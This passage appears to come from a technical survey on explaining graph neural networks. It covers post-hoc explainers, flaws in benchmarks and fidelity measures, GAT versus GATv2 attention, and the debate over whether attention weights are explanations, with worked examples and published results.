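The first part is small when the model assigns a high probability to its original prediction $\hat{y}$ on the masked graph, where $\odot$ multiplies the adjacency matrix and the mask entry by entry. The second part is a size penalty, with $\lambda = 0.005$ in the original experiments, so at a probability of 0.9 an edge is worth keeping only if it raises the probability by about half a percentage point. A further term pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, and a separate mask selects node features. The output is a small subgraph and a short list of features.

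This loss rewards confidence, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. Wang and colleagues point out that minimizing it raises the probability regardless of the model's original output. In the example above, the first term of the loss would be lower for the two-edge fragment, with a probability of 0.874, than for a fragment that reproduced the original 0.760 exactly.

Researchers also have to choose the final size of the subgraph. Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the known answer on artificial data and to 10 on real data. The method also needs a new optimisation for every prediction. Attention weights, by contrast, are available as soon as the model makes its prediction, which is much of their appeal.

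### Other post-hoc explainers

PGExplainer keeps the mutual-information objective but trains a small network to produce the masks. For each edge, the network takes the embeddings of the two end nodes and outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. Once trained, it can explain new predictions without a new search.

Gradient attribution calculates how fast the output would change if an edge became slightly stronger or weaker, which takes a single backward pass through the model. Integrated gradients, a common variant, averages this rate along a path from a baseline input, such as an empty graph, to the actual input. Wang and colleagues proved that a GCN with more than one convolution layer does not respond linearly to its edges, even for small changes, so one rate per edge can misrepresent the effect of removing that edge.

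SubgraphX searches over whole subgraphs and scores them with Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over different combinations of the other parts. This can capture joint effects but is slow. Wang and colleagues left SubgraphX out of their comparison because, with default settings, it took more than ten minutes per node on the Cora citation data. CF-GNNExplainer looks for the fewest edge deletions that change the prediction, so it targets necessity rather than sufficiency.

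These methods often disagree, and the best one depends on the data. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) scored explainers on molecules with reference explanations. The table gives some of the F1 scores, in per cent.

| Data set | Random choice | Gradients | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 20.1 | 49.0 | 31.8 | 51.7 |
| Benzene | 30.8 | 47.3 | 25.9 | 65.0 |
| Alkane | 8.9 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 26.4 |

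GNNExplainer did worse than random choice on Benzene, and gradients found nothing on Alkane. Chaszczewicz describes similar reversals in earlier comparisons. In one, SubgraphX did best on artificial graphs, while gradient methods did best on three real data sets. In another, a decision tree for choosing an explainer failed on a new data set, where the best method was one the tree never recommended.

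### Graphs unlike any in training

Most of these methods, and both fidelity measures, rely on the model's output for damaged graphs. The model never trained on such graphs, so its output may be a poor guide to how it handles whole ones. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer described this out-of-distribution problem in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020), noting that removing even one edge can split a graph in two. They proposed that explanations use only graphs that fit the training distribution.

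Later researchers tried to find more natural fragments or to correct for the model's confidence in them. To test whether better fragments would be enough, Luo and colleagues applied the reference explanations as masks and compared the resulting graph embeddings with the originals. The embeddings still shifted clearly, so choosing the right edges did not solve the problem.

They trace the shift to the mask itself. Multiplying a message by 0.5 removes some of its influence, but also makes it smaller. If all messages are equally large and a mask halves half of them, their mean squared size falls to

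$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 0.625$$

of its original value. The shrinkage builds up over the layers. A drop in the prediction can then come from the loss of an edge's information or simply from smaller numbers throughout the network.

As a remedy, Luo and colleagues replace part of each message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, \epsilon.$$

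The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and pure noise at $\rho = 0$, but its expected squared size is the same at every $\rho$. An explainer built on this idea improved average recall, the share of reference edges it found, by 8.67% over the best competitor on eight benchmarks. The noise removes one source of the mismatch by keeping message sizes realistic, but it may leave others, such as unrealistic directions, because a trained network's messages do not point in random directions.

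### Changes in seed, settings and graph

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested how stable GNNExplainer's results are on a problem with a known solution. They generated 300-node graphs of two kinds. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges connect random pairs of nodes. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours, which creates a few large hubs. The two kinds therefore differ mainly in how node degrees vary.

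Each node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, how many of its neighbours are connected to one another, and its core number, which measures how deeply it sits in a densely connected part of the graph. The researchers trained GCN, GIN and graph attention models with one to four layers. All of them classified every graph correctly, but GNNExplainer often rated the neighbours' average degree or the core number as more important than the node's own degree. The scores shifted with the architecture, the number of layers, the embedding size and the random seed. Only the connections among neighbours had a consistently low score, as theory predicts. These settings also affected the scores on randomised versions of four real networks, including US airports and the internet.

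Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that users should treat GNNExplainer's feature scores with caution, but their experiment does not show that the scores are unfaithful. They trained a new model with each seed. Degree, neighbours' degree and core number are all related to how well connected a node is, so two perfect classifiers could rely on different ones. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one fixed model would separate instability in the explainer from real differences between models. Either way, an explanation of one trained model may not hold for another with the same accuracy.

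Explanations can also change when someone alters the graph. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that changing two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation while the model's prediction stayed correct. A fraudster could use this to shift suspicion onto innocent accounts by adding a few connections to them. Li and colleagues chose the edges to cause the largest change, so ordinary errors in the data should do less damage.

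One response to unstable results is to combine several explainers. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) does this with RankFusion, which merges the outputs of the best-performing explainers for a malware detection model. Combining explainers can reduce errors that differ between them, but it is unlikely to remove errors they share, such as those from testing the model on unnatural graphs.

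### Benchmarks with planted answers

Many researchers test explainers on artificial data in which they have planted the answer. Ying and colleagues designed the most common example, BA-Shapes. They started with a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes and attached 80 "houses" to random nodes. Each house has five nodes and six edges, arranged as a square with a triangle on top. They also added random edges, one for every ten nodes. The model must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. For a node in a house, the planted answer is that house's edges. On this and three similar data sets, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives, which included gradients and the attention weights of a separate model.

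Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected in 2021 that a model may solve such a task without using the planted shape, so an explainer that correctly reports what the model used would score poorly. They noted that the model may treat one class as the default, as with houses and rings, or may need only part of the shape. It may also be too inaccurate to assume that it found the shape at all. An explainer can also score well trivially, for instance by always choosing the nearest nodes.

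Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that a model can rely on only part of the house shape, even on BA-Shapes itself. They trained a three-layer GCN and then showed it only selected parts of the houses. For nodes in the middle of a house, the triangle or the square alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the full house. An explanation containing only the triangle would be faithful and more compact, but it would lose points for the missing edges.

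A similar shortcut exists in Tree-Cycles, another of the original data sets, which attaches rings of six nodes to a binary tree. Nearly all nodes in the tree have one or three neighbours, while most nodes in a ring have two. *DT+GNN* identifies the rings by finding nodes with two neighbours and then the nodes next to them, so it does not have to check whether a ring closes.

A model can be highly accurate and still rely on shortcuts. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates example graphs that a trained model assigns to a class, to show what the model has learned. One model, trained to classify graphs by the shapes planted in them, was 99.64% accurate. The generated examples suggested that it identified one shape, House-X, by a rule looser than the shape's actual definition. Eight other shapes satisfied this rule, and the model was very likely to classify them as House-X too.

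The scoring can also overstate an explainer's accuracy. Ying and colleagues used AUC to measure how well an explainer ranks the edges of a house above all others. There are so many edges outside the house that an explainer can get a high AUC by ranking most of them low, even if it places several above the true ones. Himmelhuber and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer on the top nodes of houses, yet its six highest-ranked edges included only 65% of the house on average. Its top 20 edges included 98%, but most of those edges were outside the house. The usual cutoff of six also relies on knowing how many edges the correct explanation has, which would not be known for real data.

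Trimming an explanation to a smaller subgraph can change the model's prediction. On BA-Shapes, the model gave a different label to 19% of GNNExplainer's final subgraphs, 18% of PGExplainer's and 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's. CF-GNNExplainer's figure is less surprising because it looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction, and those edges may not be enough to produce the prediction on their own. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend rejecting any subgraph that changes the label. They also suggest testing which part of the shape a trained model needs before deciding what the correct explanation is.

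Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer proposed three benchmarks, Infection, Community and Saturation, to avoid these problems. In Infection, some nodes of a random graph are infected, and every other node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. The expected explanation is the shortest path between the two nodes, and the test uses only nodes with a single such path. This rules out redundant evidence, because removing any edge of the path changes the true distance. The label also depends on the graph outside the path, since a distance of three requires that no infected node is closer. According to Chaszczewicz, none of the explainers tested did well on all three benchmarks. Researchers have since used Infection and BA-Shapes to test attention weights as well.

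Real data rarely comes with a known correct explanation, so researchers still depend on removal tests such as Fid- and Fid+. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures can detect a bad explanation by applying them to explanations known to be false.

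## Attention over the edges of a graph

A model with attention computes a weight for each neighbour with every prediction, so the weights can be read without the searches or altered graphs that post-hoc explainers need. Whether the weights explain anything depends on how the model computes them.

### Query, key and value

Attention began in machine translation, where it let a model draw on different words of the source sentence for each word it produced. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general form. Each item $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and each item $j$ that it can attend to has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Then

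$$e_{ij} = \text{score}(q_i, k_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(e_{im})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

The score measures how well a key fits the query. In the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, it is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $c_i$ is the weighted average of the values. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

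### The graph attention network

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, brought this mechanism to message passing. In their model, the GAT, each node attends only to its neighbours and to itself. One layer computes

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(e_{ij}), \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big).$$

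The matrix $W$ and the vector $a$ are learned, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The main difference from a GCN is that the learned weight $\alpha_{ij}$ replaces the fixed coefficient $c_{ij}$. Dhole and Yang (2022), in *A Bird's-Eye Tutorial of Graph Attention Architectures*, point out that a GAT has no separate value vectors. The same $W h_j$ goes into both the score and the message.

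Paper 3 in the five-paper graph has papers 1, 2 and 4 as neighbours. To keep the arithmetic short, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves the features unchanged. Let $a$ consist of (0.5, −0.5) for the receiving paper and (1, −1) for the sending paper. Paper 3 contains "neural", which adds 0.5 to each of its scores. A sender adds 1 if it contains "neural" and subtracts 1 if it contains "genetic".

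| Sender | Sum | After LeakyReLU | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 (neural) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.416 |
| Paper 2 (genetic) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.905 | 0.084 |
| Paper 3 itself (neural) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.416 |
| Paper 4 (genetic) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.905 | 0.084 |

The weighted sum for paper 3 is (0.832, 0.168), whereas the GCN's was (0.539, 0.577). Papers 2 and 4 get equal weights, although only paper 2 shares paper 3's topic. No choice of $W$ and $a$ could give them different weights in this layer, because their features are identical and the score uses no other information about them.

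A GAT usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $a$. For Cora, Veličković and colleagues used two layers, with eight heads in the first and one in the second. The model classified 83.0% of the test papers correctly, compared with 81.4% for a GCN with the same number of hidden features. On a data set of protein interactions, the GAT had an F1 score of 0.973, compared with 0.934 for the same architecture with equal weights for all neighbours and 0.768 for the best version of GraphSAGE the researchers could find. Unequal weights therefore helped, but most of the improvement over GraphSAGE came from other parts of the design.

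### The argument for reading weights as explanations

Veličković and colleagues wrote cautiously that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation. They drew the Cora network with thicker lines for larger weights, but left interpreting them to future work because it would require knowledge of the subject matter.

The full argument for treating attention weights as explanations has four premises:

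1. An embedding mixes features and connections, so a person cannot read from it which relations produced a prediction.
2. Attention gives one readable number per relation.
3. That number tracks how much the relation affects the prediction.
4. A model that is free to attend anywhere will put its weight on the relations that matter.

If all four hold, the largest weights identify the relations behind a prediction. Researchers have mostly relied on parts of this argument. According to *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026), several graph models use attention to become more interpretable because the weights are an intuitive signal of what the model uses. The paper is cautious about this idea because researchers dispute it. *GraphToolbox* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) presents forecasting software that can draw attention weights on a map of the electricity network, but warns that the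 weights do not establish a causal link between a connection and a forecast. A survey, *Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026), concludes that these models could still be made much more interpretable.

Message passing mixes features and connections. The equations alone are enough to test the claim that attention gives one readable number per relation, but only experiments on trained models can show whether attention weights track effects on the model's output.

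The Cora model has nine attention heads across two layers, and each head computes a weight in both directions, so one citation has 18 attention weights. For their drawing, Veličković and colleagues summed the weights from the eight first-layer heads in both directions, which hides any disagreement between heads and leaves out the second layer. The original GAT also computes its weights without edge features, so the weight between two accounts with given embeddings is the same whether they share a device or only an internet address. Later models include edge features in the attention score.

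### One ranking for every node

A GAT weight also depends less on the pair of nodes than its two subscripts suggest. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?*, showed this with a distinction between two kinds of attention:

- Attention is static if, for any setting of the parameters, some key scores at least as high as all the others for every query.
- Attention is dynamic if, for any assignment of one key to each query, some setting of the parameters makes every query score its assigned key highest.

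A GAT layer is static, and the proof takes only a few lines. Split $a$ into $a_1$ for the receiver and $a_2$ for the sender, and write $r_i = a_1^\top W h_i$ and $s_j = a_2^\top W h_j$. The score becomes

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j).$$

For a given receiver $i$, the number $r_i$ is the same for every sender. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger than $\alpha_{ik}$ exactly when $s_j$ is larger than $s_k$, whatever the receiver. Each attention head therefore has its own single ranking of all the nodes in the graph, given by the senders' scores $s_j$, and the attention weights in every neighbourhood follow that ranking.

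The receiver can only change how sharply the weights differ, and often it has no effect at all. The exact value of $r_i$ matters only when some of the sums $r_i + s_j$ in a neighbourhood are positive and others negative. If all the sums are positive, $r_i$ adds the same amount to every score, so softmax cancels it and the weights are proportional to $\exp(s_j)$. If all the sums are negative, the weights are proportional to $\exp(0.2\,s_j)$. Campagne and colleagues saw a case of this kind in their forecasts of French electricity demand, where the attention weights on one graph reduced to a single score per sending region.

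In the worked example, paper 4 is about genetic algorithms and contains "genetic". It attends to itself, to paper 5, which has the same topic and the same word, and to paper 3. The sums are 0.5 for paper 3 and −1.5 for the other two, which gives weights of 0.527 for paper 3 and 0.237 for each of the others. Paper 4 therefore takes more than half of its new embedding from the one paper on a different topic. Reversing the signs in $a_2$ would correct the weights of paper 4, but paper 3 would then give more weight to papers that contain "genetic". A single head cannot make every paper give more weight to neighbours that contain the same word as it does.

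### GATv2

Brody and colleagues removed the restriction by changing the order of operations. Their revised model, GATv2, applies the vector $a$ after LeakyReLU instead of before it:

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\, \text{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big).$$

In the original GAT, $a$ is applied directly after $W$, so the two act as one linear step. GATv2 puts LeakyReLU between them, which makes the score a small neural network of both embeddings that can respond to combinations of the two. Brody and colleagues proved that GATv2 attention is dynamic, using the fact that such a network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous scoring function on the pairs of nodes in a graph.

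For the five papers, two hidden units are enough. Take $a = (1, 1)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both papers contain the same word, the hidden units are 2 and −2 in some order, and the score is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. If the words differ, both units are 0 and the score is 0.

| Receiver | Sender | GAT weight | GATv2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 3 (neural) | Papers 1 and 3 (neural) | 0.416 each | 0.416 each |
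| Paper 3 (neural) | Papers 2 and 4 (genetic) | 0.084 each | 0.084 each |
| Paper 4 (genetic) | Paper 3 (neural) | 0.527 | 0.092 |
| Paper 4 (genetic) | Papers 4 and 5 (genetic) | 0.237 each | 0.454 each |

The two models give identical weights for paper 3, so inspecting only that paper would not reveal that one model compares the two papers while the other just gives more weight to papers containing the word "neural".

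Brody and colleagues designed a task called DictionaryLookup to test whether the restriction matters in training. Each graph has $k$ key nodes, which carry a letter and a number, and $k$ query nodes, which carry only a letter. Every query node has an edge to every key node, and the model must predict the number that belongs to the query's letter. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from graph to graph, so the model has to find the key node with the matching letter each time.

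A GAT with one head could not fit even the training graphs, regardless of their size or the training time. In one example with ten queries, all ten attended mostly to the eighth key. A GAT with eight heads fitted the training graphs but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both training and new graphs with a single head, even with 100 keys.

On real data, the difference between GAT and GATv2 varies. GATv2 was more accurate on all 12 benchmarks that Brody and colleagues tried, but sometimes only slightly. On a large citation network, the best results were 71.87% for GATv2 and 71.59% for GAT. GraphSAGE, which uses no attention, did better than both on two data sets for predicting missing links. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) reports almost no difference on Cora, with 80.4% for GAT and 80.7% for GATv2. On Roman-Empire, a data set in which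 only about 5% of edges join nodes of the same class, GATv2 reached 71.0% and GAT 56.1%.

Brody and colleagues suggest that GAT is sufficient when the same nodes are influential for every node. Veličković agreed that this may have been true of the citation networks for which GAT was designed. A widely relevant survey paper could reasonably rank first in every neighbourhood there.

A GAT weight is the coefficient on $W h_j$ in the weighted average that one head passes to node $i$ in one layer. Each head ranks the same neighbours in the same order for every node that shares them, so a high weight from $j$ to $i$ is not evidence of anything special about that pair. If a GAT for fraud detection gives most of an account's weight to one neighbour, an investigator should check whether that neighbour also comes first for other accounts. In GATv2 the ranking can differ between nodes, though training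 may still produce the same ranking for every node.

### When attention can find the useful edges

Even a score that depends on both nodes is computed only from their embeddings. In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) studied when that is enough. They note that people often use graph attention expecting it to distinguish edges within a class from edges between classes. This expectation is one version of the premise that free attention settles on the relations that matter.

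*Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) and Fountoulakis and colleagues both use random graphs from the contextual stochastic block model. Each node belongs to one of two classes, and two nodes have an edge with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are not. The 2024 paper uses the simplest version, in which each node has one feature, drawn from a bell curve centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Fountoulakis and colleagues allow many features. In both versions, the ratio $\kappa = \|\mu\|/\sigma$ describes how clearly the features separate the classes.

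When $\kappa$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, a suitable attention function can distinguish edges within a class from edges between classes. If edges within a class are more common, it spreads a node's weight evenly over neighbours of the same class and gives almost none to the others. If edges between classes are more common, it does the reverse, because neighbours that reliably belong to the other class are also informative. Either way, the model classifies every node correctly. But features this clear also allow a linear classifier to label every node correctly without using the graph.

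The original GAT cannot do this with one head even when the features are clear. An edge within a class joins two positive nodes or two negative ones, so both of those sums $r_i + s_j$ would have to lie above some threshold, and both sums for mixed pairs below it. That is impossible, since the two sums for matching pairs and the two sums for mixed pairs have the same total:

$$(r_+ + s_+) + (r_- + s_-) = (r_+ + s_-) + (r_- + s_+).$$

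When the features are less clear, every attention function that sees only the two nodes' features makes mistakes. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that, with high probability, it misjudges at least a fraction

$$2\,\big(1 - \Phi(\kappa)\big)^2$$

of the edges between classes, where $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\kappa$. This is about 5% for $\kappa = 1$ and 19% for $\kappa = 0.5$. For the GAT, they also proved that at almost every node, at least 90% of the neighbours in each class get a weight within a constant factor of the uniform value. The theorem leaves room for moderate differences between weights, but in their simulations the weights clustered around the uniform value.

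Fountoulakis and colleagues considered an ideal attention function that always identifies which edges connect nodes of the same class. Even with this function, the model misclassifies some nodes if the features are weak enough, because averaging over the right neighbours does not remove all the noise.

With a larger scaling factor, the same attention function gives a node's link to itself a very high weight, so the model in effect classifies each node by its own features. When the features are clear, this also labels every node correctly. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because two models can make the same correct predictions while one spreads its weight over many neighbours and the other largely ignores them. Fountoulakis and colleagues conclude that there may be more than one kind of good attention weights.

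The theorems on success show only that suitable parameters exist. The researchers set these parameters by hand in their experiments, so training might find different ones. The 5% and 19% bounds apply only to attention over raw features. In a later layer, each embedding already includes information from neighbours, which can make the classes easier to separate. Real data also rarely consists of two classes with bell-shaped features.

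### Learned weights and plain averages

The attention weights measured in trained models are often close to uniform. *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) reported that GAT weights on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer were almost always uniform within a neighbourhood, even for nodes with many neighbours. *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (2022) found the same pattern on all the citation networks it tested. *Heterophily-Aware Graph Attention Network* (2023) found that the weights of both GAT and GATv2 were very close to a plain average, so a model that can rank neighbours differently for each node does not necessarily learn to do so.

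One reason may be that a plain average over neighbours already works well on these graphs. Cora is strongly homophilous, so most of a paper's neighbours share its class. In da Costa and Modenesi's runs, a GCN with fixed coefficients classified 80.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, no worse than GAT. The training method may also contribute. Veličković and colleagues set a random 60% of the attention weights to zero at each training step, which could make a model less likely to rely on any single neighbour.

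How sharply attention focuses also depends on the layer. *Even Sparser Graph Transformers* (2024) measured the entropy of attention weights, which is highest when the weights are uniform and zero when one node receives all the weight. The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of nodes. For paper 3 in the worked example, it is 3.1 out of a possible 4, even though the largest weight is five times the smallest. On every data set, attention was most even in the first layer and sharper in later ones. When the models attended only along the original edges, however, the weights were generally not very sharp in any layer.

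Comparing attention weights across a graph can be misleading when they are nearly uniform, because each weight then depends mostly on how many neighbours the node has. A node with one neighbour splits its weight between that neighbour and itself, giving the neighbour about 0.5, while a node with nine neighbours gives each about 0.1. A list of the largest weights in the graph would therefore mostly contain edges into nodes with few neighbours. Multiplying each weight by the number of nodes attended to corrects for this by making every uniform weight equal to 1. In the worked example, paper 3's scaled weights are 1.66 for paper 1 and 0.34 for paper 2.

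Attention can be much more selective on heterophilous data. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so da Costa and Modenesi replaced it with a function that can, and how readily it does so is learned during training. On Cora, the learned function was almost identical to softmax. On Roman-Empire, it set 42% of the weights to exactly zero. Among edges that had zero weight in every head, 9% in the first layer and 1% in the second joined nodes of the same class. They report about 44% for the remaining edges, but that figure probably includes each node's link to itself, which always counts as a match. Only about 5% of the data set's edges between different nodes join nodes of the same class, and the percentages for the zero-weight edges are based on a few dozen labelled edges per run. The comparison therefore does not establish that the model mainly dropped edges between classes.

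Da Costa and Modenesi tested whether the zeros mattered by switching the trained model back to softmax, which lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 65.4%. Removing random edges at the same rate instead lowered it to 59.4%, so the choice of edges made a difference to this model. But the seven-point drop overstates the benefit of exact zeros, because the switch to softmax also changed the weights on all the other edges, and a GATv2 trained with softmax from the start reached 71.0%.

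The zeros also differed between heads. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of edges had zero weight in every head, so an edge with zero weight in one head nearly always had nonzero weight in another.

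## Whether attention weights show what the prediction depends on

Reading attention weights as explanations assumes that a relation with a larger weight has a larger effect on the prediction. The equations do not guarantee this, because a weight only scales a message, and the output also depends on what the message contains and how later layers transform it. Researchers have tested the assumption on trained models, and the results depend heavily on how they turn the weights into scores.

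### Weight and contribution

Suppose a node attends to two neighbours with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If their values have sizes of 0.1 and 5, they contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the node's new embedding. The second neighbour has a ninth of the first's weight but contributes more than five times as much.

Removing a neighbour also has a side effect, because softmax then gives its weight to the others. If $c$ is the weighted average over all neighbours and $c_{-j}$ is the average without neighbour $j$, the difference is

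$$c - c_{-j} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(v_j - c).$$

So the effect of removing a neighbour depends on how far its value $v_j$ lies from the average. Removing a neighbour whose value equals the average has no effect, however large its weight.

In the GAT example with five papers, paper 3 gives paper 1 a weight of 0.416 and paper 2 a weight of 0.084, a ratio of about five to one. Removing paper 1 lowers paper 3's total for "neural" from 0.832 to 0.712, while removing paper 2 raises it to 0.908. The changes, 0.120 and 0.076, differ by a factor of only 1.6 and go in opposite directions. The weights do not show the difference in direction because softmax never produces a negative number.

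Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters in models for text and images. For each prediction, they removed the word or image region with the largest score. If the score was positive but the model became more confident without that part, they counted the explanation as a failure. The table gives the failure rates for attention alone and for attention multiplied by its gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the attention weight).

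| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign, which lets a score mark part of the input as evidence against the prediction. But the version that uses only the size of the gradient, which like attention has no negative scores, still reduced failures by 38% to 75%. Much of the improvement must therefore come from ranking a different part of the input first. Multiplying attention by the size of the value vector, which would correct the example with 0.09 and 0.5, did about as badly as attention alone. Failures also became more common with more layers.

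### The dispute in language processing

The best-known argument about attention as explanation concerns text classifiers from before transformers became widespread. In these models, a recurrent network processes a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer uses that average to classify the text.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when the word is left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews from IMDb. For posts from hockey and baseball newsgroups, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The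 other two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both data sets. They suggest that τ was lower with the recurrent network because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. A large weight on the vector for "waste" is then partly a weight on other words. The same applies to a graph model with several layers, because from the second layer on, each neighbour's embedding contains features of other nodes, including the node that attends to it.

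Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the trained model fixed. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same output, 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive. Even shuffling the review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in all their data sets. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are strong evidence. For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, changing the weights changed the prediction.

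Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. They had not shown that any single model would produce all those weights. Reviews in the IMDb data average 179 words, and a two-class classifier reduces all the word vectors in a review to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

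Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own. The simplest replaces the learned attention weights with uniform ones and retrains the model. This lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes data. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the news data from their later tests.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. For comparison, they trained adversarial models to imitate the original model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original's. The table gives the simple model's F1 scores.

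| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

This test shows that the original weights were far from arbitrary, since they mark words useful for the task. It doesn't show that the original model's prediction depended on those words. The adversarial models also supported part of Jain and Wallace's case, because on all four data sets Wiegreffe and Pinter could train a model with very different attention and nearly the same F1 score as the original. They advise caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, but argue that attention can still provide a plausible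 one.

Their test with uniform weights also applies to graphs. A GCN, which uses fixed coefficients, classifies papers in the Cora citation network about as well as a GAT, so learned attention adds little there and its weights can explain little about the predictions. Roman-Empire is a better dataset for studying attention weights because GATv2 is far more accurate than GAT on it, so the choice of attention clearly matters.

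Recent work on large language models has found similar gaps between how much attention an input receives and how much it affects the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told not to use a particular word. Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five messages intended to change a model's behaviour. Only one had any effect, and it was not the one that received the most attention.

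### Graph tasks with known correct attention

Text rarely comes with a correct set of attention weights, so Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, designed graph tasks for which they could calculate one. Their models attend to nodes instead of edges, giving each node one weight for the whole graph and discarding nodes whose weight falls below a threshold.

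In the Colors task, every node is red, green or blue, and the model must count the green nodes. The correct attention divides all the weight equally among the green nodes. In Triangles, the model counts triangles, and a node's correct weight is proportional to the number of triangles it belongs to.

Knyazev and colleagues trained some models only to count correctly, which they call unsupervised attention. Others received an additional loss for deviating from the correct weights. They also trained models without attention and ranked the nodes by deletion, removing one node at a time and recording the change in the output $y$:

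$$\alpha_i = \frac{|y_{-i} - y|}{\sum_j |y_{-j} - y|}.$$

The table shows the results for GIN on Colors. The AUC measures how well each ranking separates green nodes from the others, with 50 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one.

| Model | AUC of node ranking | Accuracy, familiar sizes | Accuracy, larger graphs | Accuracy, larger graphs with new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, nodes ranked by deletion | 99.2 | 96% | 71% | 26% |
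| Unsupervised attention | 72 | 94% | 13% | 11% |
| Supervised attention | 99.8 | 100% | 96% | 89% |

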